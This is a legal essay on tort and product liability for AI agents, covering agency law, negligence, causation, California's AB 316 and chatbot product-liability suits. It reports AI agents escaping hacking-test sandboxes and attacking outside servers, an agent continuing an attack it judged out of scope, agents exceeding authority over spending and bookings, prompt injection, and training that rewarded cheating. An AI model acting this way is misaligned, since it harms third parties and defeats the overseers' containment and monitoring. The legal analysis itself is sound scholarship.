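A human employee usually has one employer. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that an AI agent takes direction from several parties at once. One company trains the model, another may host it and write its standing instructions, a third may add prompts and tools, and the user sets the task. When these directions conflict, the provider's safety rules generally override the user's wishes, so the agent cannot give any one party the undivided loyalty that agency law expects.

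The paper illustrates this with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent. The software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must answer personally to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's. According to the paper, the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to take full responsibility for whatever the software does.

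Divided loyalty is a serious problem for the author, but it matters much less to a stranger whom the software defames. For strangers, the important question is who had control. Agency law also allows two or more principals to appoint the same agent to act for them in the same matter, under section 3.16 of the Restatement. That doesn't quite describe the accounting firm and its AI supplier, because the firm simply bought a product from the supplier.

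A closer comparison is a crane operator whom one company hires out to another. When the operator injures someone, courts usually ask which company had the right to control the work that caused the injury. In the accounting case, the firm chose the task and gave the agent internet access, while the developer trained the model and decided what it would refuse to do. Both controlled something that contributed to the break-in, so a court could reasonably hold either or both responsible.

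For Yao, the user's liability depends on how they gave the instructions. A user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent resembles the customer of an independent contractor, so they are not automatically liable for the method. Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay that, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would hold mainly responsible whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend could share the blame.

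This seems fair to an individual using a consumer product but is less persuasive for a business. The Restatement's test is whether the principal has the right to control how the work is done, and a firm that could have restricted its agent has that right even if it didn't use it. The accounting firm is also both user and deployer, and Yao's scheme tends to excuse users but hold deployers responsible.

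Having several principals is much less of a problem when a developer tests its own model. OpenAI trained the ExploitGym agents, wrote their instructions and ran the environment they escaped from. Anthropic shared some of that control with Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments. In these cases, the lack of an underlying tort is the bigger obstacle to vicarious liability.

### Rulings that treat the output as the company's own

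Three well-known rulings have held a company responsible for what its AI system produced, or allowed a claimant to argue that it was. None depended on treating the software as an employee.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* came before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

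The tribunal held the airline liable for its own negligence. It did not decide that a chatbot can commit a tort or that respondeat superior covers software. Moffatt was a customer, so the case offers little guidance on liability to strangers. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday* involves agency law. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that those employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to Workday. She saw no good reason to treat decisions made through software differently from decisions made by people.

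The alleged agent was Workday, the company, so the ruling does not make software anyone's agent. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated. It also relied on federal employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so the ruling is hard to apply to an ordinary tort claim. More broadly, the ruling means that a company selling an AI system may be directly liable for decisions its customers delegate to it.

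In the most recent of the three, a regional court in Munich ruled on May 28, 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the system had mixed the publishers up with disreputable companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held Google directly liable for them (LG München I, 2026). Google therefore could not use the legal protections that search engines and hosting services have for other people's material. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

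PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court denied Google host privilege for three reasons. The summaries had their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a remedy. Google also argued that users could check the linked pages, but the court did not accept that this was the users' responsibility.

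The court ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, but did not award damages. The order is a preliminary injunction, which does not require proof of fault under German law, and it comes from a court of first instance. Google said in June that it would appeal. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Techdirt, thinks that if other courts adopt the ruling, liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

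The 2026 break-ins differ considerably from these cases. Air Canada and Google used their systems to give the public information, and Workday allegedly used its software to reject applicants on employers' behalf, so it was natural to treat the results as the companies' own. OpenAI never meant its agents to have any contact with Hugging Face. A court could still treat the intrusion as OpenAI's own act, which would avoid the question of whether software can be an employee. But Hugging Face would then need to show that OpenAI itself committed a tort, most obviously negligence, since nobody at the company intended the attack.

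## Negligence: what reasonable care requires and how to prove its absence caused the harm

A negligence claim does not depend on whether software can commit a tort, because the wrong is the company's own carelessness. Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI ran its tests badly. The supplier in the accounting example would argue that the firm or the developer put too few limits on the agent.

According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, a negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of an injury that led to damages. The claim fails if any of these elements is unproven.

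### Who owes a duty of care

In most American states, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of care to the people it endangers, including strangers. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), software developers' two main duties are to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. A deployer's duty depends more on its relationship to the victim. A hospital that uses an agent owes its patients much more than a retailer owes the owner of a website its agent happens to visit.

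Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, so they can dismiss a case before a jury hears it. In some states that decision depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) worries that developers will win at this stage by arguing that nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent did. Abungu wants courts to accept as a general rule that it is foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and to leave the detailed facts for later in the case.

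The justification is that developers partly cause the unpredictability by choosing designs that perform well over designs that they could understand and predict. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use it as a defense. This argument is persuasive when applied to developers but less so for a deployer, which had no part in those choices. The proposal also covers only personal injury, such as the death of a heart patient whom a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moved down the list. It would not cover the break-ins of 2026, which injured nobody.

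### Weighing the cost of a precaution

A defendant breaches its duty by being less careful than a reasonable person in the same position. The best-known attempt to make this precise comes from a case about a barge. It broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944 while the man in charge of it was ashore, hit a tanker and sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

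B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours, because the harbor was crowded and barges were constantly being moved.

Suppose a developer is about to test how well its agents can hack, and an escape would cost outsiders $10 million. The figures in this example are invented. Since no precaution is perfect, P is the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of an escape.

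| Precaution | Burden (B) | Chance of an escape | Expected loss avoided (P × L) | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test machines from the internet | $200,000 | Falls from 5% to 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Also pay staff to watch every run | $500,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $50,000 | No |
| Pay the same staff after agents have escaped once | $500,000 | Falls from 20% to 10% | $1,000,000 | Yes |

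The last two rows involve the same staff at the same price, but the answer changes because the earlier escape showed that the isolation was much weaker than the developer had thought. OpenAI was in roughly this position in early July, when it resumed its tests.

The burden of a precaution includes how much it interferes with the activity, as well as its financial cost. A court might accept that leaving OpenAI's hacking classifiers on would have defeated the purpose of the test. This argument is much weaker for the automatic reviewer, which OpenAI already had and could presumably have set to block only actions outside the test environment.

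Courts rarely have such exact figures, and jurors usually don't see the formula. California's standard jury instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan quotes this instruction in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and doubts that fine economic distinctions will impress jurors. The formula is probably more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting a verdict.

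Herbosch thinks the main questions for deployers are whether they chose an agent suited to the task and supervised it properly. The accounting firm did not need to read everything its agent wrote. But if the job required only two folders of invoices, giving the agent open internet access is hard to defend, because restricting it would have taken almost no effort. Such limits may also work better than asking an employee to approve every step, because people are bad at watching routine work. Herbosch notes that someone who must repeatedly override warnings may miss one that matters.

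### What counts as evidence of reasonable care

Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had received weather reports by radio. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand, who decided this case too, held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

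AI developers have few settled customs. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that claimants will probably have to prove negligence, which is harder while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all let models out of their tests. A defendant could cite this as evidence that it was no more careless than anyone else, while a claimant could reply, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was careless.

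A developer's own safety framework may be better evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish protocols that address, among other things, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Courts generally let jurors see that a company broke its own rules but do not treat this as negligence in itself, because that would give companies a reason to write weaker rules. A developer could reply that SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so the developer's framework was not meant to cover a smaller break-in.

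Earlier incidents matter because they give companies notice of a danger. Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, argues that after the Hugging Face attack no company can say it didn't know that agents might escape a test and attack real systems. That argument helps people harmed since OpenAI's disclosure in late July, but not those harmed earlier, so Hugging Face will have to rely on what OpenAI already knew, especially what OpenAI's staff discovered in June.

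Hugging Face probably can't use OpenAI's later safety improvements as proof of negligence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally excludes such evidence so that defendants aren't discouraged from fixing dangers. But if OpenAI let those improvements lapse and its agents attacked someone else, the new victim could use them to show what precautions OpenAI knew how to take.

### Negligent supervision and entrustment

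An employer that knows an employee is dishonest but leaves him alone with customers' money may be liable for negligent supervision if he steals it. The theft does not have to fall within the scope of his employment, because the employer is liable for its own failure to act on what it knew. But many courts require that the employee committed a tort, which would be a problem for a claimant who compared an AI agent to an employee.

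Young children are a better comparison. A four-year-old is generally too young to be legally negligent, but parents who know their child throws stones at cars and do nothing can be liable for the damage. Similarly, a court could hold a company liable for failing to restrain an agent it knew was likely to stray from its task, even though the agent has no legal duties.

Such a claim depends on what the company knew about the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew of worrying tendencies in their models before the break-ins. An accounting firm that bought a reputable agent last month may not know of any such tendencies, so a claim against it would be much weaker.

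Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. It could apply to a developer that supplies a powerful hacking agent to a customer it knows is incompetent or malicious. It fits less naturally when a deployer gives an agent an administrator's password, because the agent is not a person. The claimant can instead argue ordinary negligence, since it may be careless to give an agent a password it doesn't need.

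### Whether care would have prevented the harm

The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Herbosch thinks this will be difficult when the complaint is about poor programming or training, because well-trained agents also make mistakes. The supplier would have to show that a better-trained agent would probably have left its server alone, which might require experts and access to the model.

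A claim that OpenAI failed to contain its agents is easier to prove, since an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot break into a supplier's server. OpenAI has also published experiments that support Hugging Face's case. They suggest that the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its commercial products would have made such an attack much less likely. OpenAI could reply that these experiments may not show how hundreds of agents would behave while encouraging one another.

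The claimant should also choose carefully which missing precaution to allege. If Hugging Face complained only that OpenAI was slow to fix the flaw its agents used in June, OpenAI could answer that the July escape used a different flaw. A better complaint is that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests before it understood how the agents were communicating, because the attack would probably not have happened in July if the agents had not been running.

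Sometimes nobody can say whether more care would have made a difference. In medical cases, some courts compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery, and Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI. Another option is to make the defendant disprove causation. The European Commission proposed a presumption like this in 2022 but has since withdrawn it.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes market share liability for victims who cannot tell which company's system harmed them. This rule divides the damages among companies according to their sales. Courts have mostly confined it to DES, a drug that many manufacturers sold in identical form. The rule seems a poor fit for break-ins, because models differ and investigators can often trace an attack to one company.

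### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A defendant whose carelessness led to harm is liable only if that carelessness was also the proximate cause. This usually means that the harm was the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. The defendant does not need to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

Two British cases show that liability can depend on how a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker let a cover slip into a vat of molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted, burning a man nearby.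 The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim.

OpenAI would describe the Hugging Face attack in detail and argue that no one would have expected agents to rebuild a hidden message board and combine two previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face would say simply that agents in a hacking test hacked the wrong target. Lior favors the more general description for alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues different goals from the ones people gave it, because AI companies know that such failures are inherent in the technology and release it anyway. The general description seems right for hacking tests too, because attacks on outsiders are the main reason to isolate the agents.

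An ordinary user's position is less clear. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user may never have imagined this, but he arguably should have expected some kind of rule-breaking when he asked for a place in a full class.

### An agent's choice and an outsider's trick

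A company might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. A deliberate act by another person sometimes does this, but an AI agent is not a legal person. Its decision is more like the behavior of an animal. A farmer who leaves a gate open is still responsible when his cow walks through it, because that is the risk he was supposed to guard against.

If an outsider manipulates the agent, a human wrongdoer has intervened, but the company can still be liable if it should have guarded against that kind of interference, much as a hotel that leaves its master key on the front desk shares the blame for a theft. Lawyers sometimes call this failure an "enabling tort". Herbosch therefore expects intervening acts to matter little in AI cases, though under English law a later party's gross negligence can relieve the first party of liability.

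Prompt injection is a well-known attack, so the accounting firm and its developer would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice. They would have a better defense if the attacker used a technique nobody had seen before, mainly because there might then have been no reasonable precaution to take.

### The defense that California bars

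Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which the legislature passed as AB 316, stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. It has been in force since January 2026.

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, is mostly preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with this argument and cited the Air Canada case as a failed attempt. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability.

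The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. Under the final text (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026), defendants may still raise any other affirmative defense, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

In a California court, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents decided by themselves to attack Hugging Face, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the attack. The same evidence of surprising behavior could support both arguments, so judges will have to work out which one the defendant is making. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on the first argument "narrow but targeted". The ban does not help a claimant who cannot prove carelessness.

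### Logs as evidence

A human bookkeeper who broke into a server can testify about why he did it, but the only record of an agent's reasons may be its logs, which the defendant usually holds. According to Losey, OpenAI's investigation has covered more than seven billion logs, while Hugging Face saw about 15,000 to 17,000 attack events. Hugging Face can use its own records to show what the agents did to its systems, but not what people at OpenAI knew in June.

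In an American lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand those records through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A company must preserve its records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable to the company.

Losey wants companies to keep the raw logs and the details needed to interpret them, such as which model was running, what permissions it had and what the humans decided. The agents' written reasoning can be especially revealing. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. This suggests that a fairly simple monitor reading the agents' reasoning could have raised an alarm. That bears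 on how easily OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but it does not prove that anyone there was careless.

Courts will need to be careful about who wrote each message, since anyone could post on the message board under any name. The agents themselves raised concerns about impostors there.

Herbosch treats keeping accurate logs as part of reasonable care, and a company without them will find it hard to show that it was diligent. But liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which could even lead to punitive damages. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own records, which a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might not have done. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation that makes developers investigate risks in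 advance.

### Inferring negligence from the accident

A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness without knowing what the defendant did wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse and hit a passer-by. The court allowed an inference of negligence because properly handled barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Lior gave Axios the modern example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

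Some courts require that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. A developer testing its own model may meet this requirement, but a developer whose customer was running the agent probably does not. Other courts ask whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position. This test is more flexible, but there is little history from which to judge whether an agent's break-in to a stranger's server ordinarily results from carelessness or is something even careful companies can't entirely prevent. An internet connection that was supposed to be off, as in Anthropic's tests, looks much more like carelessness.

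Ramakrishnan would give courts a more definite rule. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The jury could then decide for the claimant but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Many states already have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction, so the change would be fairly modest. It would help claimants most against companies that publish little about their accidents.

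### Harm despite reasonable care

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the problem of agents that harm third parties even when everyone has taken reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites an English case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, in which Lord Reid said that cricket should not be played where it cannot be played without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous misbehavior as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

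This is a good answer when the remaining risk is large, but it doesn't help when the risk is small and the activity is useful. In the invented example, a developer that isolated its machines still faced a 1% chance of an escape, and under the formula it did not have to pay $500,000 to halve that chance. If the agents escaped, their victims could lose $10 million and have no claim in negligence. Strict liability would cover that loss, but Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law.

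### Financial loss without physical damage

Finally, the claimant must prove damage of a kind that negligence law recognizes. This may be the biggest obstacle for victims of break-ins, because the law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss.

An English case, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), illustrates the rule. Workmen carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory lost electricity. Metal in the factory's furnace was damaged, so the factory recovered the metal's lost value and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for four more batches it could have processed during the power cut, because they were not physically damaged. American courts apply a similar rule. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost income when a large gas leak drove away local residents.

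The usual reason for the rule is that one careless act can cause financial losses to a huge number of people. If everyone who lost money in a power cut could sue, the damages might be far out of proportion to the mistake that caused it.

Much of the harm from a break-in is financial, because the victim has to pay to investigate, replace passwords, rebuild systems and reassure customers. Ramakrishnan describes an agent that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, so that the owner spends a lot of money understanding and stopping the threat. He concludes that tort law currently offers the owner no remedy. Hugging Face is in a similar position, although it could try to argue that the agents damaged its systems. Experts cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say that US law may not cover rogue agents, and this limit on recovering financial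 losses is a good reason to take them seriously.

The supplier in the accounting example has a better claim because the agent corrupted its records. If a court treats the records as property, the supplier can probably recover the resulting losses as well. If not, its $400,000 loss is purely economic. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

The law makes exceptions for people in a special relationship, such as a professional adviser and a client who relies on the advice. Hugging Face might argue that it had such a relationship with OpenAI because OpenAI was its customer, but the Modal customer may not have that argument.

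Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a new duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit fraud or other acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if humans did them. One of his reasons is that a developer creates the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer hires a person who already has them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The dissent pointed out that the loss was purely financial, but the majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud.

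The proposed duty would mostly avoid the danger of unlimited claims, because a break-in usually has a few identifiable victims. To cover the 2026 incidents, it would have to apply to testing as well as release. A court would also have to extend *Moore* from a dishonest banker to software, and courts outside New York do not have to follow *Moore*.

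## Product liability in the United States: is an agent a product, and when is it defective?

The supplier in the accounting example could also sue the developer for selling a defective product. Under section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965 and widely followed, a business that sells an unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the injuries and property damage it causes, even if the business was careful. The supplier would not need a contract with the developer. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), a case about a woman hit by a reversing road grader, the Florida Supreme Court extended the rule to foreseeable bystanders.

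The supplier would still have to show that the agent is a product and that it was defective. American courts have decided very little about either question for AI agents, so most of the guidance comes from cases about cars, apps and chatbots.

### The three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a soda bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when made exactly as planned. It has a warning defect if it comes without reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. Most states allow strict liability claims for all three (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026).

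Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that makes purchases. If the design includes a spending limit but a corrupted update removes the limit from one customer's copy, that copy has a manufacturing defect. If the developer never built a limit, the customer's claim is for a design defect. If customers have to switch the limit on and nobody tells them, the claim is for failure to warn.

Most claims about agents will probably concern design, because customers usually share the same underlying model. Courts use two main tests.

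Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The test suits the accounting example, since nobody expects invoice software to break into a stranger's server. However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience tells jurors how safely a product should perform. The court thought ordinary drivers had no clear idea how a car's parts should behave in every kind of crash. A developer could make the same argument about an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle. The test may also help victims less over time, because people who keep reading about break-ins by agents may come to expect them to be less safe.

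The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The third Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, although jurors judge the design instead of the designer's conduct. California is more generous to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they only have to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help claimants in cases about agents, because the developer has the test results and knows which alternatives it considered.

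An alternative design for an agent might look like one of these:

| Alternative design | Harm it might have prevented | What the developer could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions, so that the agent can open only the folders and websites its task requires | The break-in at the accounting firm's supplier | Customers want a general-purpose agent and know best what it needs to reach |
| Human confirmation of payments and irreversible steps | The deletion of PocketOS's database | Constant requests make the agent less useful, and people start approving them without reading |
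| Automatic monitoring that blocks suspicious actions | An attack like the one on Hugging Face | Monitoring costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate work |

The reply about permissions is fairly weak, because a developer can make narrow permissions the default and let customers widen them. Requiring confirmation is easy to justify before a rare, irreversible step such as deleting a production database, but much harder to justify before every click.

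Someone suing over another company's agent could cite the experiments OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack to show that a safer design, with monitoring and other safeguards, was feasible. But the same experiments would help OpenAI if someone sued over its commercial agents, which already have the safeguards it tested.

A claimant should probably focus on the software around the model. Nobody knows how to build a model that never misbehaves, so such a model is not a reasonable alternative design.

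### Bad training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not fit AI neatly, but argues that there is a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Claimants would then have to show only that the model departed from what the developer intended and that this caused the harm, without proposing an alternative design or arguing about its costs.

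A manufacturing defect usually affects a few units, but it can affect a whole production run. A contaminated ingredient can spoil every can of soup in a run, and the soup still departs from the recipe. Bad data could therefore be a manufacturing defect even though it affects every copy of a model. A better objection to classifying it this way is that choosing the data is often a design decision. If a developer knowingly trains a model on cheap, unreliable data to save money, the model matches its intended design.

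Herbosch's argument therefore works best for mistakes and sabotage. OpenAI, for example, found that its training process had sometimes rewarded cheating, which it presumably did not intend. An attacker might also slip harmful examples into the training data. The claimant would still need evidence of the intended design, perhaps the developer's own description of how its models should behave. Courts may resist extending the argument much further, because if every unwanted action counted as a departure from the intended design, developers would be strictly liable for nearly everything their agents did wrong, and the separate rules for design defects would rarely matter.

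### Warnings to the customer, harm to a stranger

A developer can warn its customers, but not a stranger whose server an agent might attack. The supplier would have to prove that the accounting firm would have restricted the agent if the developer had properly warned the firm.

Anthropic's publications about its models' reckless tendencies could help claimants in a negligence case, but in a failure-to-warn case Anthropic could cite them as the warning. Whether they were an adequate warning would depend on how likely an ordinary business customer was to find and understand them. Under the third Restatement, a warning doesn't generally excuse a seller who could reasonably have designed the danger out of the product. For example, a developer that could reasonably have limited an agent's access to a customer's bank account generally wouldn't be excused because it had advised the customer to be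 careful.

### Is software a product?

The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Mass-market software arguably meets this test.

The main difficulty is that courts do not generally treat ideas or information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting a guidebook, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because their complaint was about the book's contents. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart as a tool, much like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

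Later courts have disagreed about whether apps and websites are products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a lawsuit by a man who said it had distracted the driver who hit him. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court held that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims against the companies continue. A month later, a federal judge in California considered similar claims one feature at a time and found that some features were enough like physical products to be treated as products.

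On this feature-by-feature approach, an agent has a good chance of counting as a product, because the claim is usually about what it did rather than the ideas it expressed. But a developer could argue that it provides a service, since customers pay for access and never own a copy. That argument is stronger for an agent that a consultant builds for one client than for one that thousands of businesses buy off the shelf. The European Union's new directive avoids the dispute by defining software as a product.

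### *Garcia* and the ChatGPT cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known American ruling on whether an AI system is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the lawsuit to go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that conversations with the characters may have harmed Sewell, but that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

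Judge Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. A component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it is substantially involved in building the component into the finished product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the chatbots' underlying technology and supplied computing infrastructure they needed.

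Agents often have a similar supply chain, as the coding agent in the PocketOS incident did. If such an agent injured a stranger, a model developer that had only sold access to its model would have a better defense than one that had helped design the agent.

The ruling has limited authority. Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her reading of Florida law. According to Rinkerman, the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, so there will be no trial or appeal on these questions. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

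California may provide a fuller answer. In February 2026, San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) approved putting twelve lawsuits against OpenAI before one judge, in a coordinated proceeding known as JCCP 5431. Five of the eight lawsuits in the original petition involved deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the petition, ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because of design features such as its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms and its tendency to affirm whatever users felt.

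Some of the claims are about a particular version of ChatGPT. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, blame the version that followed the upgrade to GPT-4o. Agents will raise the same issue, because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight and an unsafe design may soon have changed.

The *First Amended Complaint* of Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both is sensible because the negligence claims could survive even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

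The February order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. It also stopped OpenAI from continuing any challenge to the complaints, the usual way for a defendant to seek an early ruling that its software is not a product. California's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court in October.

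No court appears to have published a ruling yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or has a defect. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a separate lawsuit over two deaths, but the issue was whether that lawsuit should wait for the state cases.

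### From chatbots to systems that act

If California's courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that an agent running on the same model is not. Some of the lawsuits may also show whether victims can recover damages for injuries that did not depend on their own use of ChatGPT. In one of the twelve, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven federal lawsuits that also call ChatGPT defective (Michigan Public, 2026).

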